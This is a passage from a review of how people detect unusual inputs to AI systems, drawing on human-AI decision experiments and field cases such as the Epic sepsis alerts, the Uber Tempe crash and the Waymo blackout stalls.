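| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, every group was less accurate than the AI alone. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but no group significantly outperformed the AI, and on the biographies every group remained clearly worse. On the tasks about defendants, the gap narrowed because the models' accuracy fell more than people's did. On the pretrial task, for example, people's unaided accuracy fell by 5 points and the model's by more than 13.

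People also agreed with the two defendant models about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. Some of this drop is expected, because a person and a model whose errors are unrelated agree less often as they become less accurate. Given the accuracies in the table, that would account for about 3 points of the drop.

In the pretrial task, people were less likely to agree with the model's wrong predictions when the defendant was young, and the same drop occurred in the group that never saw a prediction. When a question has only two answers, agreeing with a wrong prediction means making the same mistake as the model, whether or not the person knows what the model predicted. The result is therefore evidence that people and the model made different mistakes on unfamiliar cases, which is useful for a second check. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising the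 AI's mistakes on these cases, but the result is not evidence that anyone noticed the model was performing poorly.

People also had little to notice, because a defendant aged 22 or a two-line biography is ordinary to most of them, even if the model has never processed one.

In a randomised experiment on covariate shift, Chiang and Yin (2021, *You’d Better Stop!*) found that people relied on the model more for unfamiliar data than for familiar data. Making them aware that the model might perform differently on different data reduced this excess reliance. Letting them see charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help.

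Liu and colleagues found a weak version of the same pattern with the biographies, where people generally agreed with the AI slightly more often on the unfamiliar, shorter texts. They suggest that people turned to the AI because a short text gave them too little information to decide confidently. If so, people may decide how much to rely on a model by how hard they find a case, which is a poor guide when an unusual case is also hard for the model.

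In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight overall but made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. Classifiers can make very confident predictions about inputs far from their training data, so people might look least carefully at some of the inputs that most need attention.

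### Do explanations help?

An explanation of how a model reached its answer could reveal that its reasoning does not suit the case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by having participants estimate New York apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some participants could see the model's formula, including how much each bathroom added to the price, while others saw only its prediction.

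One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overestimated its price. Participants who could see the model's formula corrected this kind of error less than those who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. In a later experiment, they added a message pointing out the unusual combination, and participants who saw the formula no longer did worse. The message worked without explaining the model, but someone had to identify the unusual combination first, which is what an out-of-distribution detector is meant to do.

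Liu and colleagues also tested interactive explanations, which let participants change a defendant's age or number of previous arrests with a slider, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. These participants took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. They were no more accurate than people who saw a fixed explanation, and no less likely to agree with wrong predictions. But in both defendant tasks, they were more likely to say the help they received while deciding was useful.

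The researchers also asked which facts most influenced people's decisions. In the pretrial task, participants with the interactive tools were more likely to name age and less likely to name previous convictions, which were a better predictor. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex. Experimenting with the model may have drawn their attention to these characteristics.

Interviews with 15 people in a pilot study showed that they tended to reject a prediction when its explanation conflicted with their intuition. One asked why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would comply with the release terms. The pattern may be real, since someone facing a serious charge has more reason to be careful, or it may be a flaw in the model. People cannot tell which from the explanation alone, so it can lead them to overrule sound predictions as well as bad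 ones.

#### Explanations written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to turn technical explanations into ordinary prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such narratives improve decisions, but the judges were not people. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both wrote the narratives and served as the judges.

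A model predicted one French household's electricity use for the coming week. SHAP, a standard method, divided each prediction into contributions from the inputs, such as the previous week's consumption, and the language models described the result in narratives of up to six bullet points. The judges did five kinds of task, with and without the narratives.

Narratives did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. In the task most relevant here, the researchers altered the inputs and the judges had to say whether the prediction was still reliable. The judges were right 15% of the time with narratives and 30% without them. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the narratives made the anomalous inputs seem reasonable by offering plausible explanations for predictions that had no sound basis. A separate control experiment suggested that explanatory text raised the judges' confidence whatever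 its content.

These judges were poor at assessing the model even with ordinary inputs. They sorted the model's errors into four size ranges with 36% to 42% accuracy, depending on the information they received, while always choosing the most common range would have scored 48%. The experiment identifies a way a fluent explanation might hide a failure, but it is weak evidence of how often a person would be misled.

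### Warnings that change trust and warnings that change accuracy

Many studies of warnings measure how much people trust or follow an AI system, which is not the same as how often their decisions are right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A warning then makes people disagree with it in an extra share *d* of cases, regardless of whether it is right. They lose a·d correct answers and gain (1 − a)·d, so their accuracy changes by

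(1 − 2a) · d.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and people disagree with it 10 points more often, regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy falls by 6 points. If it is right 55% of the time, as the pretrial model was on young defendants, they lose 1 point. This general suspicion helps only when the AI is wrong more than half the time. It helps even less when there are more than two possible answers, because people who reject a wrong answer can choose another wrong one. A useful warning has to make people disagree mainly in the cases where the AI is wrong.

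#### General warnings and training

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach people when to doubt an AI system. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or made up by someone who never stayed there. For each review, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice with the most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. The advice was right 80% of the time.

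Some participants also did a "debugging" exercise with eight reviews. They decided whether the AI's advice was right and corrected its highlighting, then received feedback. The AI was right on only four reviews, and its highlighting was helpful on only four, so that participants would learn not to rely on either without thinking.

The exercise made people rely on the AI less, but it did not make them better at judging when to rely on it or at estimating its accuracy. He and colleagues think seeing the AI's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. The exercise may also have misled people, since an AI that is right half the time deserves much less trust than one that is right 80% of the time. All the reviews came from the same collection as the AI's training data, so the experiment does not show whether the exercise would help with unusual inputs.

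*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, reports three experiments in a medical setting. In the first, participants learned the AI's error rate, described either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. The results indicate that warning people about the risk of error makes them less likely to adopt the AI's biases. But a doctor cannot tell from a single error rate for the whole system which patient's result to doubt.

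#### Warnings about particular cases

A detector can supply a warning for each case. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Some cases were inliers, with values typical of the training data, and others were outliers, for which the AI's prediction was more likely to need a large correction.

People who received a mixture of inliers and outliers gave answers that were, on average, 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than the answers of people who received only one kind. This was because they adjusted the AI's predictions by too similar an amount for both kinds. For example, if the AI's predictions need no correction for inliers and a correction of 20 for outliers, somebody who always adds 10 will be wrong by 10 every time. People who see only outliers can settle on a suitable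 adjustment, but people who see a mixture must first work out which kind each case is.

In a second experiment, the researchers marked the outliers with a warning, marked the inliers with an "endorsement", or did both. The table shows how much each approach reduced the average distance from the best prediction.

| Message | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|
| Endorsement of inliers | 28% |
| Warning on outliers | 35% |
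| Both | 49% |

These improvements are in accuracy, not only in trust. Using both warnings and endorsements worked better than using either alone. If every outlier carries a warning, a case without one must be an inlier, so an endorsement adds no information. People apparently did not fully infer this from the absence of a warning. This matters because most detectors in use give only warnings.

The two messages together did not remove the problem. If the original penalty for mixing cases was the same in the second experiment, cutting the distance by 49% would still leave people 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than those who faced only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages still worked when values were only slightly outside the training range.

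The researchers' messages depended on whether a case's values lay outside those in the training data, which is easy to check when a case consists of a few numbers. Detectors for images make many more mistakes. When novel cases are rare, most warnings may be false even with a good detector, and people might stop responding to them, a possibility the experiments described here did not test.

#### Warnings with health predictions

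Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested warnings for health models that members of the public might use without a doctor. They first showed how badly three models could fail. A lung-sound classifier was right on 78.5% of recordings from its original source but only 2.1% of those from another stethoscope, much worse than guessing among its four possible answers. A skin classifier labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, a type of blood-vessel growth.

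Detectors that compare the correlations between a network's features, including Mahalanobis detectors, identified most of the unfamiliar inputs to the health prediction models. Park and colleagues converted the detectors' output into a confidence score and showed it alongside the models' predictions in a study with 192 participants. The score helped participants trust high-scoring results and disregard low-scoring ones. Participants also said they were more willing to make medical decisions based on the models when they could see the score.

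That response is more selective than the general distrust in the study by He and colleagues. But trust and willingness to act don't show whether people made better medical decisions. People who have learned to rely on high scores would be more likely to be misled when a detector wrongly gives an unfamiliar input a high score. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how often the detector misses unfamiliar inputs. Such misses were rare with some of the unfamiliar data in this study but are common with near-OOD data.

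### Helping people inspect groups of inputs

A person who gets a warning about a single case still has to work out what is wrong with it. Seeing many flagged cases together can make it easier to find what they have in common.

*DEEPLENS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that uses maximum softmax probability to flag unfamiliar texts, groups them by topic and shows the most frequent words in each group. Users can also compare a flagged text with a familiar one side by side, with the most important words highlighted.

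The researchers asked 24 programmers to identify the kinds of unfamiliar text in several datasets, using both the full tool and a simpler version without grouping and highlighting. They found an average of 3.54 kinds with the full tool and 1.25 with the simpler version. Their median confidence was also higher with the full tool, at 6 rather than 5 on a seven-point scale. Both versions used the same detector, so the gain came from grouping and highlighting the text it flagged. Any kind of text that the detector classifies as familiar would not appear in the groups.

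*Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (Olson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar approach with photographs of faces. The training set had 5,000 images, and the new set had 10,000, of which 1,000 contained a change. In one version, some of the new faces had glasses, smiles or neckties, and in the other, some had hats or facial hair. Sixty participants knew they were looking for differences and had 10 to 20 minutes to find them in each version.

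The tool placed training images and similar new images side by side, with the most suspicious at the top. Participants started either from a single suspicious image or from a group of similar ones. For half the participants, the tool measured similarity using features from an ordinary image classifier. For the rest, it used features from a network that estimated the density ratio, meaning how common an image was in the training set relative to the new set. A large batch of new images makes it possible to estimate this ratio, which is the inverse of the likelihood ratio that Zhang and Wischik recommend.

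The best combination was to start from a single image and use the density-ratio features. The table shows how many people found each change.

| Change | All participants (of 60) | Best combination (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Hats | 58 | 15 |
| Smiles | 33 | 13 |
| Glasses | 26 | 7 |
| Facial hair | 15 | 6 |
| Neckties | 9 | 4 |

Almost everyone found the hats, but few found the neckties, which often occupy only a small part of a portrait. Participants also reported an average of 0.5 to 1.8 changes each that did not exist, depending on the version and the tool. The best combination produced the fewest of these errors, so its results were not simply due to people guessing more.

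The network could estimate that an image was unusual for the training set, but a person had to recognise that the unusual images were of people in hats. Knowing this can help an engineer decide whether the change matters and collect suitable training data. The method is slow and needs a batch of images, so it suits investigating drift better than checking a patient's scan.

### When guidance narrows attention

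An AI system can also make people worse at noticing unusual things by helping them concentrate on their main task. Hults and colleagues reviewed four studies that measured this effect with surgical displays, which used medical images to show where structures lay inside the body. The displays did not detect novelty, but they changed how surgeons distributed their attention, as other automated guidance might.

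In the first study, 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees guided a camera to a target inside a model of a head. The model contained a screw that should not have been there and an optic nerve in a dangerous position. Seventeen participants had an ordinary camera view, and the other 15 had a display that also outlined important structures such as arteries. The outlines made navigation more accurate, but only 1 of the 15 people who had them noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17 who did not.

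This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the exact rates are uncertain because the groups were so small. The rates also depended on how the researchers asked. Only 4 of the 32 participants said they had noticed "anything unusual", but more reported the screw or the nerve when asked about it directly. The hint in the question may have prompted some of these extra reports. A surgeon who sees a screw but does not think it worth mentioning is little better as a safeguard than one who misses it.

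A second study by the same team compared outlines on the main view with the same information on a separate screen. Eight of 25 people noticed the screw with the outlines on the main view, compared with 15 of 25 with the separate screen. Almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve. This time the outlines did not make navigation more accurate, perhaps because both groups had the same information.

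Moving the guidance to a separate screen may not be enough to stop people missing unexpected objects. In a third study, 50 medical students and junior doctors searched a model head for a bulging artery, with a surgical clip as the unexpected object. Nine of the ten people without guidance noticed the clip, compared with four of the ten with guidance on a separate screen and between two and four of the ten in each of three groups with different overlays. Guidance made people faster and more precise in this study too.

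The fourth study found no clear evidence that overlays made people notice less. Surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid one. A stray swab near the edge was seen by 7 of 24 people with no overlay, 7 of 24 with the wireframe and 5 of 25 with the solid overlay. In every group, 22 people noticed a stray suture in the centre. Across the two overlay groups combined, 24% noticed the swab, compared with 29% without an overlay. With so few people, the 95% margin of error on this 5-point difference is about 22 points either way, so a moderate reduction in noticing is still possible, but one as large as in the first study is very unlikely.

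The surgeons in the fourth study only watched, while those in the first two had to handle the equipment and keep its tracking sensors in view. The fourth study's researchers suggest that this extra work, rather than the overlay, made participants in the earlier studies notice less. Their results partly support this, because people who had to count instrument movements noticed the swab much less often. Hults and colleagues point out that three of the four studies used two unexpected objects, so those three are not strict tests of inattentional blindness.

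When people notice fewer unusual cases, a team of a person and a detector can also catch far fewer. Suppose a detector catches 70% of unusual cases and its misses are independent of the person's. Together they catch 91% if the person catches 71%, the rate with the ordinary view, but only 72% if the person catches 7%, the rate with the outlines. An organisation that measures how well its staff notice unusual cases before it introduces an AI system may therefore overestimate how well they will do afterwards.

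### Results across many tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

People working with the AI did better than either alone when people had outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI had outperformed people. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference overall, which is consistent with the disappointing results for explanations in the experiments on unusual inputs.

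This may favour combining people with AI on unfamiliar inputs, where the AI's accuracy often falls and people are more likely to be the better partner. But people's advantage on such inputs helps only if they recognise them. The meta-analysis compares average performance on whole tasks, so it cannot show how often they do. The experiment by Liu and colleagues partly tests whether the combination helps. On young defendants, unaided people and the pretrial model were almost equally accurate, yet working together brought no significant gain.

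In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, even though both partly depended on the same scan.

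An average effect near zero can hide large gains and losses. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses reviewed ten intensive-care cases, with and without AI predictions of which patients would need emergency attention. The predictions strongly influenced their assessments and made their performance either slightly better or much worse. If the AI's misleading predictions include those for unusual patients, a test with mostly ordinary patients would overstate how well nurses perform with the AI.

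Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to use AI predictions properly, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. For unusual inputs, this approach depends on recognising them before cases are assigned.

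## Records from hospitals, roads and other deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers decide which inputs are unusual and can count every miss. Nobody labels the unusual cases in a hospital or on a road, so the evidence there comes from field studies, regulators' files, accident investigations and interviews. These sources cover problems that experiments rarely include, such as many unusual cases arriving at once.

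### Eye photographs that software refused to grade

Nurses in Thailand photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to check for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to study the use of a deep-learning system that reads the photographs. The clinics are in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

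Under the older procedure, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. Most nurses felt they could tell whether the disease was present, although their skill varied. The new system first checked whether each photograph was good enough to grade and rejected about a fifth of them. Nurses thought they could read some of the rejected photographs.

The quality check worked like an OOD detector for covariate shift, and the nurses' objection does not show that it was wrong. A nurse may be able to read a blurred photograph that the system would misread, and rejecting that photograph prevents an error. Finding out whether the rejections were right would require comparing the system's diagnoses of the rejected photographs with a specialist's, and observation and interviews cannot provide either. The nurses' readings would also need to be compared with the specialist's.

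Rejecting photographs also has a downside, because an ungradable photograph can be a reason to refer the patient to a specialist. If a nurse takes one photograph of each eye and rejections are independent, a system that rejects a fifth of photographs will reject at least one from 36% of patients. The real share is probably lower, since poor lighting or a restless patient tends to spoil both photographs.

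### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients from their medical records and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses had said there were too many.

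In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked whether alerts had really increased. They lined up the records of four health systems by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning (day 0 = week of first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
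|---|---|---|---|
| Day −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of alerts hardly changed at first because the hospitals were cancelling routine operations and had fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert was a better early sign. It had stayed at 9% or 10% for two months before the first cases, so the 15% in the week beginning on day 14 was clearly abnormal. Somebody monitoring that share might have questioned the alerts about a week before Michigan paused them, although one hospital's share would have fluctuated more than the combined share for 24 hospitals.

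The departure of healthier patients explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 patients who had gone by day 21 would have triggered an alert, their departure would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise came from about 410 extra alerts a day.

#### Were the extra alerts wrong?

In a 2021 letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues call the alerts spurious. They explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led the hospital's AI committee to switch the model off. One co-author chairs that committee, so the letter is partly an account of their own decision.

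Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that over a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Many alerts may therefore have been for patients who really were getting worse. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not have suited COVID-19. Correct alerts can also overwhelm staff. Karandeep Singh, who worked on both publications, says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

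A detector that checks one patient at a time would probably have found little to flag, because the model had already processed many patients with fever and the change was in the fever's likely cause. A batch test for drift could have detected that the patients were different, but not why. The staff knew about the pandemic from the news and their own wards. However, the nurses' only known reports were about the number of alerts, so the episode is better evidence that people notice a burden on their work than that they notice an unfamiliar kind of patient.

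#### Who is in a position to notice

Finlayson and colleagues divide the work of detecting such changes between clinicians and a committee that oversees the hospital's AI systems. Some changes are easiest for clinicians to notice and report, such as when patients differ from the ward's usual ones because they are visiting from another country, or when healthy people have started asking for tests because a celebrity has fallen ill.

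Other changes may not be visible there. A routine update to the records software can change how the software defines a variable, so a model receives different numbers for identical patients. Switching to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage changes what a detectable result means. The letter therefore recommends that committees track software and equipment changes and monitor the mix of diagnoses and the model's accuracy over time. It also recommends making it easy for clinicians to report concerns and telling them what happened as a result.

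### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software and the human operator did.

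The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software then labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown) and predicted its path.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Labels the woman a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | "Other", not moving | Looking down |
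| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
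| 0.02 | Loses control to the operator | Turns the wheel |

#### What the software did with an unknown object

The software had a label for unfamiliar objects, "other", and used it several times, so in one sense it recognised that the object was unfamiliar. But it treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

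The software detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. Judging by the speeds in the NTSB's table, the car was still about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled her a bicycle. At that speed, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, because the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second.

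The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in an emergency, without alerting the operator, because engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary braking. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software would only slow the car gradually. The design relied on the operator to deal with emergencies.

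#### What the operator could have done

The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concludes that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road, and names her distraction as the probable cause. It also blames Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

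About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert signalled that the self-driving system was switching off, and the operator took control three seconds later. If an alert had sounded when the software first labelled the pedestrian "other", and the operator had again needed three seconds, she would have had about 2.2 seconds and 42 metres left before the impact. Full braking could have stopped the car in about 22 metres. This assumes that she would have reacted as quickly to a different alert and had not already learned to ignore alerts about unknown objects.

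Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, but they still suggest that a simpler safeguard can be valuable if it does not depend on the main software's labels.

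Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber also told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unfamiliar objects, because Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this crash. It has the same weakness as a detector's test results when its settings were chosen using the test images.

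### A city of dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California regulator that some traffic lights were out by noon but caused its cars no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and the remote staff fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

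City officials say the problems started earlier and had more serious effects. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Her staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

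#### What the numbers mean

Public accounts also differ on how many robotaxis stalled. SFCTA wrote that more than 1,500 did. Waymo reported in its filing that 829 cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and that there were 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, so some cars must have stopped more than once. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. At most 63 stops therefore required someone to move the car, which matches SFCTA's figure of at least 63.

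Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because they are counts of different things.

#### Many reasonable requests at once

The cars could recognise and usually handle a single dark traffic light, but having so many at the same time was new. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked more like an "operational management failure" than a software failure in the cars.

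Calculations about deferral usually assume that a person is available for every case, but a small increase in demand can break that assumption. In a hypothetical fleet whose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, waits are short when the cars send 30 a minute. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to be answered. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had only about 70 remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

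Some waiting robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

#### Monitoring the whole fleet

Waymo's filing describes two changes that illustrate monitoring practice in 2026. An internal alert now sounds when cars' requests about dark traffic lights rise suddenly, so that managers can act before a backlog forms. The alert checks for drift using the cars' own requests, much as a hospital could monitor the share of patients with sepsis alerts. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout. Cars in such a region need not contact remote staff at dark lights, according to a company manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

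The second change shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks. Its effect on safety depends on how often remote staff had stopped cars from crossing at the wrong moment. Waymo's public account of the outage does not include that figure.

### How practitioners come to see trouble

The hospital and road cases mostly record what people reported or failed to do, and give little detail about how people first sense that something is wrong. For *Problem detection* (2004), Klein, Pliske and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interviews with nurses, firefighters, weather forecasters, naval officers and others. They also interviewed five wildfire commanders and three surgeons.

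Klein and colleagues tested an idea from management research that people detect a problem when the differences between what they see and what they expect add up to some threshold, which is roughly how an OOD detector with a fixed threshold works. They concluded that the idea did not fit the incidents they studied, because what counts as a difference depends on a person's experience and existing understanding of the situation.

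In one incident, an experienced nurse was supervising a trainee in a unit for newborn babies. She walked past an incubator and noticed that a baby's skin was mottled and an odd colour, and that its belly was slightly rounded. She then learned that the baby's temperature was unstable, a small wound from a blood test was still bleeding, and the trainee thought the baby seemed sleepy. She fetched a doctor, who immediately started antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

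The trainee had seen the baby's temperature fall at four readings in a row and had turned up the incubator's heat each time. She took each reading to mean only that the baby was cold, so she didn't see a pattern. Uber's software failed in a similar way when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified the pedestrian.

The rival explanation matters because someone who is not considering sepsis has no reason to combine its signs. Suppose one baby in 100 on the ward has sepsis, and each of four signs is three times as likely in a baby with sepsis as in one without it. If the signs are otherwise unrelated, seeing all four raises the probability of sepsis from 1% to 45%.

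The experienced nurse was already familiar with sepsis, however. Like the half-second mammogram experiments, the incident is therefore only weak evidence about how well people recognize dangers that nobody has met before.

#### Explaining the signs away

Expectations can also hide a problem from experienced people. In a naval exercise, the crew of a cruiser expected a raid by about 40 aircraft. When six appeared, the crew took them for the first part of the raid and sent four aircraft to intercept them. The six were a decoy, but they fitted the crew's expectations so well that they raised no suspicion. More than 30 others were approaching from another direction, and the crew found them too late to stop them at a safe distance.

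Klein and colleagues also describe how, when two things go wrong together, people may attribute every symptom to the first fault they find and miss a second one that may be more dangerous. For example, a hospital that blamed all unusual sepsis alerts on COVID-19 could overlook a software update that had also changed the model's inputs.

Some practitioners set a limit in advance, which makes it harder to explain away each small warning sign. One wildfire commander described setting an imaginary egg timer when events moved more slowly than expected, and withdrawing if conditions kept getting worse.

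The interviews cannot show how often any of this happens, because Klein and colleagues did not count types of incident. They also treat people's recollections as a source of hypotheses, not as accurate records. A nurse who remembers sensing trouble at first glance already knows that the baby was ill, and that knowledge may have changed the memory.

### What incident records leave out

An unusual case usually enters the record because it caused harm, delay or complaint. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. In one, the operator steered away from an oncoming car that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car. If the parked car had not been there, the operator's successful response would not have been on that list.

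Records also omit failures that nobody notices. If the Thai system accepted a blurred photograph and wrongly classified the eye as healthy, the nurse and patient might not find out for years. Interviews would then contain many complaints about photographs the system rejected, but few about those it wrongly accepted.

Because of these gaps, even a large collection of incidents can lead to a wrong estimate of how well people notice unusual cases. Suppose people notice 600 of 1,000 unusual cases and deal with them, and 10% of the 400 they miss end in recorded harm. The table shows how the apparent success rate depends on how often staff write up a case that ended well.

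| Successes that staff write up | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | Apparent share noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 75% |

The true share is 60% in both rows. Accident files resemble the first row, while interviews with respected experts about their hardest cases may be closer to the second.

What becomes public also depends on who has to disclose it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a regulator's conference in January at which Waymo mentioned only a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles. Waymo claimed at the time that its figures on stops were confidential, but released them three weeks later. At the March hearing, SFCTA reports, the company still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had per car.

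Hindsight distorts the existing records. People who know how an event ended tend to judge the ending more predictable than it was, and pick out the signs that pointed to it. The changing labels in the NTSB's table would have made a useful alarm only if labels rarely changed that way for harmless objects, however obvious a warning they look in hindsight. If a car tracked 1,000 objects on each trip and 1% of them changed label several times, the alarm would sound ten times a trip. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, so at that rate there would have been about 500,000 earlier alarms.

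Recordings can also understate how well a person could have seen. In the car's video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost impossible for a person to prevent. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the video.

Staff can avoid some of these problems by recording every case before anyone knows the outcome. Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model in a new setting without showing its output to clinicians. A hospital that did this and also asked clinicians to note which patients seemed unusual could count the false alarms from both the model and the clinicians, as well as successes that would otherwise go unreported.
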